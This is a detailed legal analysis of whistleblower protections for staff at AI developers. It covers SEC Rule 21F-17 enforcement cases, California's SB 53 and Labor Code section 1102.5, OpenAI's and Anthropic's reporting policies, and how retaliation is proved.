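Since August 2011, Rule 21F-17 has forbidden anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* gives the example of enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The rule makes an exception for certain information covered by a lawyer's duties to a client. If an employee has contacted SEC staff, the staff may talk to that employee without asking the company's lawyers. The rule does not mention internal reporting, so a company can still require it.

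A company can break the rule by adopting a clause, even if it never enforces the clause and no employee has anything to report. Suppose an AI policy forbids staff to contact "any regulator" without permission. The engineer in Case B has found only a breach of a red-teaming rule, which is outside the SEC's remit. The clause is still unlawful, because "any regulator" includes the SEC. Its unlawfulness doesn't help the engineer much, since a report about the red-teaming rule is still not a protected disclosure.

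The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In September 2023, the SEC (2023) fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, $225,000 over its separation agreements. A private company can violate securities law by lying to the investors who buy its shares, and AI developers raised large sums from such investors before any of them listed. The engineer in Case A could therefore have something to report to the SEC even at an unlisted developer, if the false report about the safety test misled investors. *Think Because You Are a Private Company* (2023), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, warns that the SEC believes it can investigate virtually anyone, including companies not directly involved in issuing securities.

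The rule's legal basis is less secure than its record suggests. The National Law Review notes that the rule seems to apply to everybody, whereas the statute behind it expressly bans only retaliation. One federal court in New York rejected a challenge to the SEC's authority, according to the National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024). But employers accused of using restrictive clauses have settled, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that no court has decided whether such wording impedes whistleblowers. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. A company that fought the rule in court might therefore do better than those that settled.

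### KBR and Guggenheim Securities

KBR, a Houston engineering company, had witnesses sign a secrecy statement at the start of interviews in some internal investigations, including some into possible securities violations. The statement, quoted in BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Settles With KBR On Effort To Impede Or Undermine Whistleblowers* (2015), said they could be dismissed for discussing the interview or its subject matter "without the prior authorization of the Law Department". In April 2015, KBR paid $130,000 to settle the SEC's first case over restrictive wording in confidentiality agreements. The SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) acknowledged no apparent instances of KBR stopping anyone from reporting.

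KBR told its staff that it had never enforced the statement or prevented anyone from going to the SEC. Some lawyers thought the SEC had overreached. WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* objected that the SEC had treated a restriction on discussing an interview as a restriction on reporting the underlying facts. It also warned that the order could be read as requiring companies to tell staff of their right to be whistleblowers, a dramatic expansion of the rules. The objection is weak, because the statement also covered the "subject matter" of the interview, which most employees would take to include the facts. The warning has proved accurate in practice, since companies now routinely add a carve-out to be safe.

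Under KBR's carve-out, which became a model, employees could report possible violations of federal law to any agency without the Law Department's authorisation and did not have to tell the company afterwards. KBR also agreed to try to contact employees in the United States who had signed the old statement since August 2011.

An AI developer investigating a skipped safety test will want similar secrecy. It can have good reasons to ask witnesses not to compare accounts until investigators have spoken to everyone. But if the engineer in Case A signs a secrecy statement when interviewed, the statement should make clear that the engineer can still go to the authorities.

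Guggenheim Securities, a New York broker-dealer, had a more direct clause. From 2016 to 2020, its compliance manual said that employees were "strictly prohibited from initiating contact with any Regulator without prior approval" from Legal or Compliance, and it threatened to discipline anyone who broke the rule. Staff had to confirm every year that they would follow the manual, and training slides in 2018 and 2019 repeated the ban. The SEC (2021) censured the company and imposed a $208,912 penalty, though again it knew of nobody the company had prevented from coming forward.

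Guggenheim already had a good carve-out in its parent company's code of conduct, which said from July 2016 that no company policy was intended to stop staff from reporting possible violations to an agency, "with or without prior notice to the Company". But the manual told staff to follow whichever policy was more restrictive. AI developers have a growing number of separate policies on safety, security, incidents and communications, so they could easily make the same mistake. A generous whistleblowing policy may not protect a company if its security policy tells staff to clear every outside contact with Legal.

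Before 2016, that part of the manual was meant for inquiries from regulators, for which a company can reasonably want one point of contact. Somebody then extended it to contact that employees initiated, which seems to be how the ban began.

In a third case, the SEC found that from 2016 to 2021 the video game company Activision Blizzard had required former employees to tell it if SEC staff asked them for information. The former employees did not need the company's permission to answer, but the SEC still found a violation.

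The lack of known victims at KBR and Guggenheim is weak evidence that the clauses were harmless. If a clause had kept an employee quiet, the SEC would probably never have heard of them. It is equally possible that hardly anyone read the manual. The SEC avoids having to determine whether the clauses silenced anyone by penalising the wording itself.

### Enforcement in 2026

The SEC still enforces the rule, but much less actively than it did a few years ago. In March 2026, *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers*, by the law firm Debevoise, reported that the agency had made such cases a lower priority. Whistleblower awards had also fallen steeply, to $60 million in fiscal 2025.

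On May 22, the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 departing employees had signed agreements that let them talk to the SEC but made them give up any award for doing so. Nobody is known to have stayed silent as a result, and Foot Locker had begun removing the clause before the SEC contacted it. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calls this the first such settlement since January 2025 and the first under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins.

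The size of Foot Locker's penalty suggests a change between administrations, though Troutman Pepper Locke read the case as a sign of continuity. Foot Locker paid $1,000 per agreement, while Monolith, whose clause was very similar, had paid more than $10,000 for each of its 22 agreements. Both amounts would be small for a large AI developer.

The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions for fiscal 2026 and emphasised fraud, market manipulation, insider trading and misconduct by gatekeepers. A company that put an approval clause in its AI policy today would run a fairly small risk of an SEC case this year. But the clause would remain in its files, and a later administration could be stricter. An employee might also use the clause as evidence in a retaliation lawsuit.

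### Bans in other laws

Rule 21F-17 covers only securities violations, so protection for reporting most AI concerns depends on other laws. Section 1102.5(a) of the California Labor Code is the most important for the engineer in the three cases. It forbids employers to make, adopt or enforce any rule or policy that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations of law to a government agency. As with the SEC's rule, an employer can break it without enforcing the policy. But "preventing" is a stronger word than the SEC rule's "impeding", so a company could argue that a duty to give notice discourages a report without preventing it.

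The section also refers to rules and policies but not to contracts. The Institute for Law & AI's guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, warned that developers could use broad nondisclosure agreements to neutralise whistleblower laws unless the laws made those agreements unenforceable. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such an agreement against a legitimate whistleblower, but an employee can't be sure of that in advance, so the agreement may still deter them.

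SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into a rule, policy or contract that prevents covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act's transparency rules. The developer also may not enter into a contract that prevents those employees from making disclosures protected by Section 1102.5. Both provisions protect the test engineer in Case A. Section 1102.5(a) would protect a salesperson who learned of the same skipped test from restrictive policies, but against a restrictive contract the salesperson would have to rely on courts' general reluctance to enforce it.

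Neither California law stops an employer from forbidding outside reports of a purely internal breach, as in Case B. In Case C, SB 53 invalidates the restriction only if the danger meets the statute's definition of catastrophic.

The National Labor Relations Act protects the right of most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, to act together over pay and working conditions. In *Kinder-Care Learning Centers* (1990), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a childcare company had acted unlawfully by requiring staff to take work-related complaints to management first. Staff who ignored the rule could be disciplined, so it was more than a stated preference. Similarly, a company's AI policy can say that it would like to hear complaints first, but the company risks violating the Act if it punishes employees who take them elsewhere first.

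The Act is unusually broad in protecting some complaints to journalists and customers as well as to agencies. But the complaints must relate to working conditions, which limits its use for AI staff. Two engineers who complain that their managers leave them no time to run safety tests probably meet that requirement, while one engineer who warns that a model endangers the public probably doesn't. The Board also tends to change its test for workplace rules when its political majority changes, so employers can't treat any version as permanent.

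Article 24 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive invalidates more than any of these American provisions. Member states must prevent "any agreement, policy, form or condition of employment" from waiving or limiting the rights in the Directive. One of those rights is to report directly to an authority, so a company policy requiring staff to report internally first would conflict with the Directive. Article 23 requires penalties for anyone who hinders or tries to hinder a report.

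In the United Kingdom, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids a term in an agreement between employer and worker to the extent that it "purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. The worker can ignore the term, but the section does not penalize the employer for writing it. A company therefore risks little by leaving an overbroad gagging clause in its contracts, and a worker who has never heard of section 43J may well obey it.

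### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in May 2024, required departing employees to sign broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms or give up their vested equity. According to LawAI, the terms had no end date and banned even criticism based only on public information. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts. It also released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage them.

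Rule 21F-17 does not cover public criticism of an employer, so the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC focused on other terms in OpenAI's agreements. In a letter to the SEC's chair dated July 1, 2024, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. If this is accurate, the consent requirement resembled the clause KBR had used in its interviews, and the waiver resembled the one for which the SEC had fined Monolith less than a year earlier.

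Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, obtained a copy of the letter. On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with three questions:

- whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and if so, what the new wording was;
- how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had permitted each disclosure;
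- how many SEC investigations it had faced in the same period, on what basis and with what outcome.

The second question was the sharpest because a company with lawful agreements should have no such requests to count, since nobody there needs permission to report outside. Grassley also mentioned a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date. The agreements could have kept staff who knew about this from reporting it.

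The episode led OpenAI to change its published rules. The company issued a whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. With the revision, OpenAI (2026) stated that employees have the right to report to government agencies, and named the SEC, the California Attorney General and two federal employment agencies.

It is harder to establish how the SEC handled the complaint. Debevoise's count shows that the SEC reached no public settlement with OpenAI under Rule 21F-17 between February 2025 and its settlement with Foot Locker in May 2026. The SEC normally investigates in private, so the absence of a settlement does not show that it rejected the allegations.

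### The carve-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under OpenAI's current policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority". They don't have to notify OpenAI first, and it promises not to retaliate if they report in good faith. This protection is broader than the law requires. The word "concerns" naturally covers all three cases, even Case B, which almost no statute protects. To report in good faith, the engineer must reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. OpenAI also tells staff in the policy that they can use the California Attorney General's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues".

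The wording could still be better, because it says that staff need not notify OpenAI "in advance" but does not mention notice afterwards. The corrected KBR and Guggenheim texts both expressly say that employees need not give notice afterwards. A cautious employee might wonder whether they must tell OpenAI after reporting, though nothing in the policy requires it.

A more serious uncertainty is how the carve-out fits with OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. OpenAI still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. Suppose the engineer in Case C reports a grave danger that falls short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The policy permits the report, but the law may not protect it. If it doesn't, the confidentiality agreement might still forbid the engineer to include the test results. Guggenheim's revised manual reduces such conflicts by stating that no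 agreement with the company requires staff to get authorisation to report to an agency.

Anthropic's carve-out is narrower. Its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy preserves the right to report "potential violations of law" to the authorities. This covers Case A, but read literally it omits Case C, where nobody has broken a law, and usually Case B. The omission is awkward in a policy about catastrophic risk because an employee's most important warning might concern a danger that no law yet forbids.

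The gap is smaller in practice than it looks. SB 53 overrides any restriction, including any in Anthropic's policy, on warning the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger. Anthropic has also promised, under the EU's code of practice, not to retaliate over reports of systemic risks. And AIWI notes that the policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, so another document may contain a broader exception.

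A narrow carve-out could mislead staff even though it does not itself forbid anything. An engineer who reads that violations of law are exempt from confidentiality may reasonably conclude that dangers are still confidential. It is an open question whether that impression is enough to "prevent" a report under SB 53. Anthropic could avoid giving that impression by adding a few words about dangers to public health or safety.

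### Six clauses, from lawful to unlawful

The table lists grades for six clauses that a large AI developer might put in its policy for staff in California. The grades for the second and third clauses are inferences from the wording of the laws, because none of the SEC cases described above involved such a clause.

| Clause | Grade | How settled is the law? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Please raise concerns with us. You may contact any authority at any time without telling us, before or after." | Clearly lawful | Settled |
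| 2. "You may contact any authority at any time. Report the breach internally as well." | Probably lawful | Untested |
| 3. "Report any suspected breach internally within 24 hours. You may contact any authority at any time." | Lawful on its face, but risky to enforce | Unsettled |
| 4. "Tell us after you have contacted an agency." | Probably unlawful | Unsettled, though the Activision case points this way |
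| 5. "Tell Legal before contacting an agency." | Almost certainly unlawful for the SEC, and probably for other agencies | Partly unsettled |
| 6. "Do not contact an agency without Legal's approval." | Clearly unlawful | Settled in practice by KBR and Guggenheim |

The second clause leaves the employee free to decide when to contact an authority and what to tell it. The company also has a legitimate need to know about the breach so that it can fix it. But an internal report can expose the person who made the outside one. If only three people knew that nobody had run the test in Case A, and one of them tells Compliance, managers will probably suspect that person when the Attorney General calls. A company can reduce this risk by accepting anonymous internal reports. Excusing anyone who has already gone to an authority from reporting internally would be safer still, particularly in Europe, where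 requiring both reports might count as a limit on the right to go directly to an authority.

Companies have good reasons to set a 24-hour deadline for internal reports. SB 53 gives developers only 24 hours to report the most urgent safety incidents, so they need to hear from staff quickly. Another reason is that, according to Debevoise, a company can earn a presumption that the US Department of Justice will not charge it if, among other conditions, it reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint. But 24 hours is barely enough time to find a lawyer, let alone get an answer from a regulator, so the deadline would in effect make many employees tell the company before anyone outside it.

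The deadline for internal reports could also expose outside whistleblowers to discipline. Suppose that the engineer in Case A discovers the skipped test on Monday, tells the Attorney General on Tuesday afternoon and tells Compliance on Friday. The company then dismisses the engineer for missing the deadline. In a lawsuit under SB 53, the company would probably have to prove that it would have dismissed the engineer even without the report to the Attorney General. That would be hard if other employees had reported late and received only a reminder. A sensible company would limit the deadline to safety incidents and promise not to discipline employees for reporting late internally if they had gone to an authority in the meantime.

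The fourth clause can impede reporting even though it applies only after an employee has made a report, because employees read it before they decide whether to report and learn that they can't do so confidentially. The SEC evidently accepted something like this reasoning in the Activision case, although that clause concerned requests from SEC staff, not contact that employees had initiated. Wiley's alert likewise warns companies against making employees certify that they have never reported to the government. The employer has a stronger defense under Section 1102.5(a), because a duty to give notice later may not be enough to "prevent" a report.

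The SEC's enforcement director described KBR's secrecy statement as imposing "pre-notification requirements", which suggests that the agency objects to compulsory notice, as in the fifth clause, as well as to compulsory approval. New York, New Jersey and Ohio make notice to the employer a condition of protection for some outside reports, so a company there might say that the clause only repeats state law. The clause would still be unlawful if it covered reports to the SEC. The company should instead explain that state protection may depend on notice and that the company itself does not require it.

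The sixth clause gives the company a veto over outside reports, and no large employer is likely to defend it in court. A company might keep the clause but limit it to breaches of internal rules that don't also break the law, as in Case B. California's bans would probably allow that. But staff would have to work out whether breaking a red-teaming rule also breached the published safety framework, and so SB 53. An engineer who wasn't sure would probably ask Legal, which would give the company the advance warning it cannot lawfully demand.

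## Whether a report made because the job requires it is protected

An employee who reports a suspected breach to Compliance, as the job requires, may have less legal protection than a colleague who goes straight to a regulator. California protects internal reports of lawbreaking even when making them is part of the job. Some other laws protect only people who have also told an authority. Courts have sometimes ruled that staff who are paid to find problems were just doing their jobs when they reported one.

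### Warnings that staff are paid to give

US lawyers call warnings that employees give as part of their job "duty speech". Red-teamers, evaluators and compliance staff at AI developers routinely give such warnings in test results, launch reviews and memos. State laws do not protect duty speech consistently, so Ganz and Koch expect some employers to argue that these employees have no claim as whistleblowers.

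The best-known case on speech that is part of an employee's job is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). In 2000 Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, concluded that a sheriff's deputy had seriously misrepresented the facts to get a search warrant, and wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the case. His supervisors went ahead with the case, and Ceballos alleged that they then gave him a different post, transferred him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion. The Court held, five to four, that the constitutional right to free speech did not protect the memo, because Ceballos wrote it as part of his official duties and not as a citizen.

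Under this ruling, a public employee who writes to a newspaper may have more constitutional protection than one who writes the same thing to a supervisor. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, called it "perverse" to give staff a reason to go public before talking frankly to their superiors. The majority replied that public employers could avoid the problem by welcoming internal criticism, and that statutes such as Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code already protected whistleblowers.

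*Garcetti* does not apply to AI companies, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. But some courts have applied similar reasoning to private employers. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a personnel director warned her company that it might be breaking federal overtime rules, and the company fired her soon afterwards. A federal appeals court rejected her retaliation claim because monitoring compliance was her job and she had not stepped outside that role to make a complaint of her own. A compliance officer at an AI developer does similar work.

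The majority in *Garcetti* said that employers cannot restrict employees' rights by writing excessively broad job descriptions, and told courts to look at what employees actually do. By the same reasoning, a code of conduct that requires everyone to report breaches does not make an ordinary engineer a professional investigator.

### What Congress changed for federal employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal employees, raised the same problem. In *Huffman v. OPM* (2001), the Federal Circuit, which then heard appeals in these cases, ruled that the Act did not cover reports employees made through normal channels as part of their normal duties, or complaints to a supervisor about that supervisor's own misconduct. Elaine Kaplan, the official in charge of protecting federal whistleblowers, voiced concern about the decision five days later in the Office of Special Counsel's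 *Special Counsel Expresses Concern Over Court's Narrow Interpretation* (2001).

The *Huffman* ruling affected people whose work resembled AI safety work. One Army employee's job was to identify where military installations could comply better with the rules and to help them improve. According to *Bivings v. Department of the Army*, a Department of Justice brief in the case, a judge found that *Huffman* left this employee's reports unprotected. *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees*, the Merit Systems Protection Board's guide to the law as it then stood, said that employees whose duties included making a disclosure had to "avoid using normal channels" to qualify for protection. Employees could therefore lose their protection by following their employer's reporting procedure.

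In 2012 Congress restored protection for reports made in the normal course of an employee's duties, but it required the employee to show that the agency had a retaliatory motive, not only that it acted because of the report. In 2017 Congress limited this extra requirement to employees whose principal job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing. In *Salazar* (2022), the Merit Systems Protection Board treated the 2017 change as a clarification of the 2012 law, and so applied it to older cases too.

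Nikesha Williams, a quality assurance specialist for the Defense Department, benefited from that change. Williams inspected work at a Raytheon plant in Massachusetts and told management about several failures to meet requirements. The department dismissed her in October 2016, during her probation, citing performance and conduct. An administrative judge threw out her appeal without a hearing because she had not adequately alleged a retaliatory motive. The Merit Systems Protection Board reversed that decision in *Williams v. Department of Defense* (2023) and ordered a hearing. It told the judge to apply the extra requirement only if investigating and disclosing wrongdoing was her main job and she had made these reports in the normal course of it.

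A general duty to report does not meet that description. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Amicus Briefs Argue Against Additional Burden in Whistleblower Cases* (2016) made this argument for a purchasing officer and a teacher who had reported wrongdoing but had not been hired to look for it.

It is less clear whether the higher standard should apply to inspectors. The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled in *Farrington v. Department of Transportation* that Kim Farrington, an aviation safety inspector, had to meet it. Her lawyer argued on appeal that Congress meant the standard only for a narrow group of professional investigators, the Fed Circuit Blog (2025) reported. The appeals court ruled against her in February 2025 without an opinion. Senator Chuck Grassley, the sponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, later supported her petition to the Supreme Court in the *Brief of Amici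 Curiae Senators Charles Grassley and Ron Wyden* (2025).

None of these rules governs private AI companies, but legislators could copy them into an AI law. The test engineer in the three cases would probably not have to meet the extra requirement, because the engineer's main job is to measure what models can do. A compliance employee who investigates breaches of the safety framework probably would. That employee is also the most likely to find out about a skipped test, so an AI law would do better to omit the requirement, as Ganz and Koch recommend.

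### How California treats duty speech

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects a report of suspected lawbreaking "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". The legislature added these words effective 2014, although Advocate Magazine's *This is not a race* notes that many California courts had already read the law that way.

In Case A, the engineer might mention the skipped test in a routine status update to a manager. The update can be a protected disclosure even though writing it is part of the job. It can be protected even if the manager already knew about the skipped test, because the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that an employee can "disclose" a violation to somebody who is already aware of it. This matters for safety staff, who often work with the managers responsible for the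 decisions they criticise.

SB 53's whistleblower section does not repeat the words about job duties, but it protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and it covers their reports to superiors. If a court excluded reports made as part of the job, the section would protect hardly any of the internal warnings it was written to protect.

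Which employees count as risk staff is less clear. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not restrict who may use its anonymous channel for concerns under SB 53, and suggests that the company treats all its employees as covered. Even if it does, that would not bind a court, so the statute might not cover a salesperson who used the channel to warn of a catastrophic danger.

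Protecting reports made as part of the job does not help an employee whose job is to talk to someone the statute does not cover. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his contacts with METR, but the company disputes his account. Even if he is right, section 1102.5 does not cover reports to METR, because it is a private evaluator and not a government body or a superior.

### Internal reports and the Dodd-Frank Act

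In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Paul Somers could not sue under the Dodd-Frank Act because he had reported suspected securities law violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. The Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and the court applied that definition to the Act's ban on retaliation. Somers had also missed the 180-day deadline for filing a complaint under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

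Because of the decision, Dodd-Frank protection depends on the order and form of an employee's reports. The SEC's current rules require the employee to report to the agency in writing before the retaliation happens. Once the employee has done so, Dodd-Frank can also protect an internal report about the same matter, even if the employer doesn't know about the report to the SEC.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects purely internal reports of investor fraud at listed companies, even when reporting is part of the employee's job. In *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley* (2010), a case brought by an internal auditor, the Labor Department's review board found nothing in the Act that requires employees to go beyond their assigned duties to be protected.

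### Good faith and reasonable cause under SB 53

SB 53 lets covered employees report through a large developer's anonymous channel if they believe in good faith what they report, but it protects them from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI criticises this mismatch, which matters most if the company works out who sent a report.

Suppose a colleague of the engineer posts a screenshot in which an unreleased model seems to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. The engineer is horrified and files an anonymous report that evening, without opening the evaluation file linked with the screenshot. The file records that a biologist had checked the answer and found the crucial steps wrong. Managers work out who sent the report and dismiss the engineer for causing needless alarm.

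The engineer was sincere and so was entitled to use the channel. Reasonable cause is doubtful, because most test engineers would have opened the file before reporting a catastrophe. Ganz and Koch describe the standard as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. The standard may therefore be stricter for a safety specialist than for a new recruit.

The engineer would probably have had reasonable cause, despite being wrong, if access to the file had been limited to another team, or if the engineer had read the file and had good scientific grounds for disagreeing with the biologist. An engineer who has time to check should do so and record what they checked.

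Section 98.6 of the Labor Code might fill the gap. It forbids employers to punish employees for exercising "any rights afforded them", and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) explains that these are rights under the Labor Code. SB 53's channel is in the Labor Code, so the engineer could argue that using it in good faith exercised such a right. Developers would reply that the legislature deliberately chose a higher standard for protection. The argument is untested, and the legislature could settle the matter by making "good faith" the standard both for using the internal channel and for being protected afterwards. Few people would abuse such a rule, because a knowingly false report would still be unprotected.

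Company promises are a weak substitute for legal protection. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate also depends on a reasonable belief. According to AIWI, internal policies do not normally create enforceable rights without explicit wording to that effect, and standard "at-will" clauses in US employment contracts preserve the employer's discretion.

### Compliance staff and SEC awards

The SEC's award programme normally gives no award for information that people obtained because their main duties involve compliance or internal audit. The limit also applies to people at outside firms that a company hires for such work or to investigate possible violations, and to directors and officers who learn of a problem through the company's own reporting system. The SEC did not want these people to profit from reporting problems that the company had paid them to find and fix.

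There are three main exceptions. The SEC can pay a compliance officer who reasonably believes that:

- a report is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors;
- the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation.

It can also pay a compliance officer who has waited at least 120 days after telling the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or a supervisor. If those people already knew, the 120 days start when the officer making the report received the information.

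Ordinary employees who report internally have 120 days to go to the SEC if they want it to treat them as having reported on the earlier date, whereas compliance staff who rely on the last exception must wait 120 days after their internal report before going to the SEC. Suppose the company in Case A has misled investors about the skipped test, and a compliance officer tells the chief legal officer on March 1, 2027. Unless another exception applies, the compliance officer must wait until June 29 to report to the SEC and be eligible for an award.

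The SEC has paid whistleblowers under these exceptions. In 2014 it awarded more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties who reported a problem internally, then went to the SEC after the company failed to act within 120 days.

The limits affect only money, so a compliance officer who reports to the SEC on the first day has the same protection from retaliation as anyone else. The limits would not apply to most test engineers, since evaluating a model is not compliance work in the usual sense, but they might apply to someone whose main task is to check whether the company follows its safety framework.

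### Contractors and embedded evaluators

California's whistleblower laws protect employees, but Section 1102.5 counts some "client employers" as employers, so a red-teamer on an agency's payroll might be able to sue the AI developer as well as the agency. The definition of a client employer leaves out many salaried professionals, however, so it may help a data labeller more than a senior security researcher. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to employers, suggests that AI developers make sure their contractors' practices also comply with SB 53, because California defines employment broadly and can hold joint employers liable.

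Some evaluators work inside a developer but for another organisation. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

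These evaluators may see as much as the test engineer does, but they do not have the engineer's rights. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against its covered employees, and an evaluator employed by METR is probably not one of them. SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts has the same limit, so the evaluator's access agreement should explicitly allow reports to authorities.

If METR fired an evaluator in California for telling the Attorney General that a developer had broken SB 53, the evaluator could probably sue METR under section 1102.5. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect someone evaluating a listed developer such as Anthropic, because the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it covers employees of a public company's private contractors. The Act would protect only reports of matters such as investor fraud, and only if the evaluator's organisation counted as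 a contractor.

A developer is more likely to retaliate by withdrawing an evaluator's access or declining to renew the agreement. Employment law was not designed for this, and an evaluation organisation that loses access to a leading developer can no longer do much of its work. Ganz and Koch recommend extending whistleblower protection to organisations that assess AI risks and to their staff. The agreements could also limit a developer's grounds for ending access, which would not require new legislation.

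Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom US bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access but could mislead employees. A bank employee who tells an examiner about a violation has told a government authority, whereas an engineer who tells an embedded METR evaluator about a skipped test has told a private organisation. The engineer would be wise to tell a manager or the Attorney General as well.

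### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit to punishing someone for a report, so the result often depends on who has to prove what. Claims under Section 1102.5 follow the same two-step test as SB 53. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

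The Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses a similar test, which the Supreme Court examined in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage-backed securities for UBS customers, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew his reports, and the bank soon dismissed him despite a strong performance review. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that it must find retaliatory intent.

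The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Murray did not have to prove retaliatory intent. He had to show only that his report contributed to his dismissal, even if his supervisor bore him no ill will. The ruling helps safety staff, whose managers may sincerely regard them as obstructive or "not a team player". But in February 2025, thirteen years after Murray's dismissal, the appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had defined a contributing factor too loosely.

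The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) also created a rebuttable presumption in the employee's favour if the employer retaliates within 90 days of certain protected activity. According to the Senate committee's analysis, the employee needs to show only that the employer knew about the activity and took adverse action within that period. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason, which the employee can try to show is a pretext. In the committee's example, an employer could still fire a worker caught stealing the day after a complaint, because it could easily rebut the presumption.

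If the engineer in Case A tells Compliance about the skipped test on March 1, 2027, the 90 days end on May 30. A dismissal on May 20 would trigger the presumption, but one on June 10 would not, although a court could still treat the timing as evidence. An employer could wait until June, but it would then have to explain why it had tolerated the supposed misconduct for three months.

The presumption may not cover every report that SB 53 protects. Section 98.6, which contains the presumption, expressly covers conduct protected by Chapter 5 of that part of the Labor Code. Section 1102.5 is in Chapter 5, so the presumption clearly helps in Case A. SB 53's whistleblower section is in a separate Chapter 5.1, so an engineer in Case C who warned of a catastrophic danger but alleged no violation would have to rely on Section 98.6's broader words, "any rights afforded them".

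Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the presumption, arguing that courts already considered timing and that a 90-day gap sometimes proved little. But employees seldom have access to the emails and meeting notes that would show why a manager acted. The bill's author cited a state report showing that just over 90% of retaliation complaints to the Labor Commissioner were dismissed. Some of those complaints were no doubt weak, but the figure also fits the author's view that workers struggled to prove their employer's motives.

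### When the duty helps and when it hurts

An internal report gives the employee evidence that the employer knew the employee had raised a concern. There can be no retaliation without that knowledge, and a dated email to Compliance is much better proof of it than a conversation. The email can also weaken the company's defence against the authorities. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but the company in Case A will struggle to use that excuse if it leaves its false report online after the engineer has told Compliance that nobody ran the test.

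A duty to report promptly can discourage people who have already missed the deadline from reporting at all. Suppose the engineer learns of the skipped test on March 1, spends three weeks checking the logs and finding a lawyer, and then reports. The company thanks the engineer but dismisses them for breaking its rule that staff must report breaches promptly. The company might never have learned of the delay without the report, so anyone else who has waited too long now has a reason to stay silent.

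The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration faced this problem with rules on reporting injuries. In a 2012 memo to its regional offices, it accepted that employers have a legitimate interest in prompt reports, but warned that discipline for a late report could be a pretext for punishing the report itself. It told investigators to consider whether the breach of procedure was minor or deliberate, whether the employee had a reasonable explanation and whether the punishment was disproportionate. The same questions would be sensible for an AI company's reporting rule. An engineer who reports a serious allegation three weeks late can more easily defend the delay if they spent it checking the allegation than if they did nothing while a dangerous model remained in use.

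How the company treated other employees may matter even more. In *Williams*, the board told the judge to consider whether the agency had taken similar action against comparable employees who had made no disclosures. If six people knew about the skipped test and the company disciplined only the one who eventually reported it, the reporting rule would look like an excuse. To enforce such a rule fairly, the company would also have to discipline the people who said nothing.

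A court can order a developer to stop retaliating while a case under SB 53 continues. According to the text on FindLaw, such an order does not prevent discipline for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". A developer might argue that late reporting is unrelated, but that argument seems weak when the late report and the protected report are the same document.

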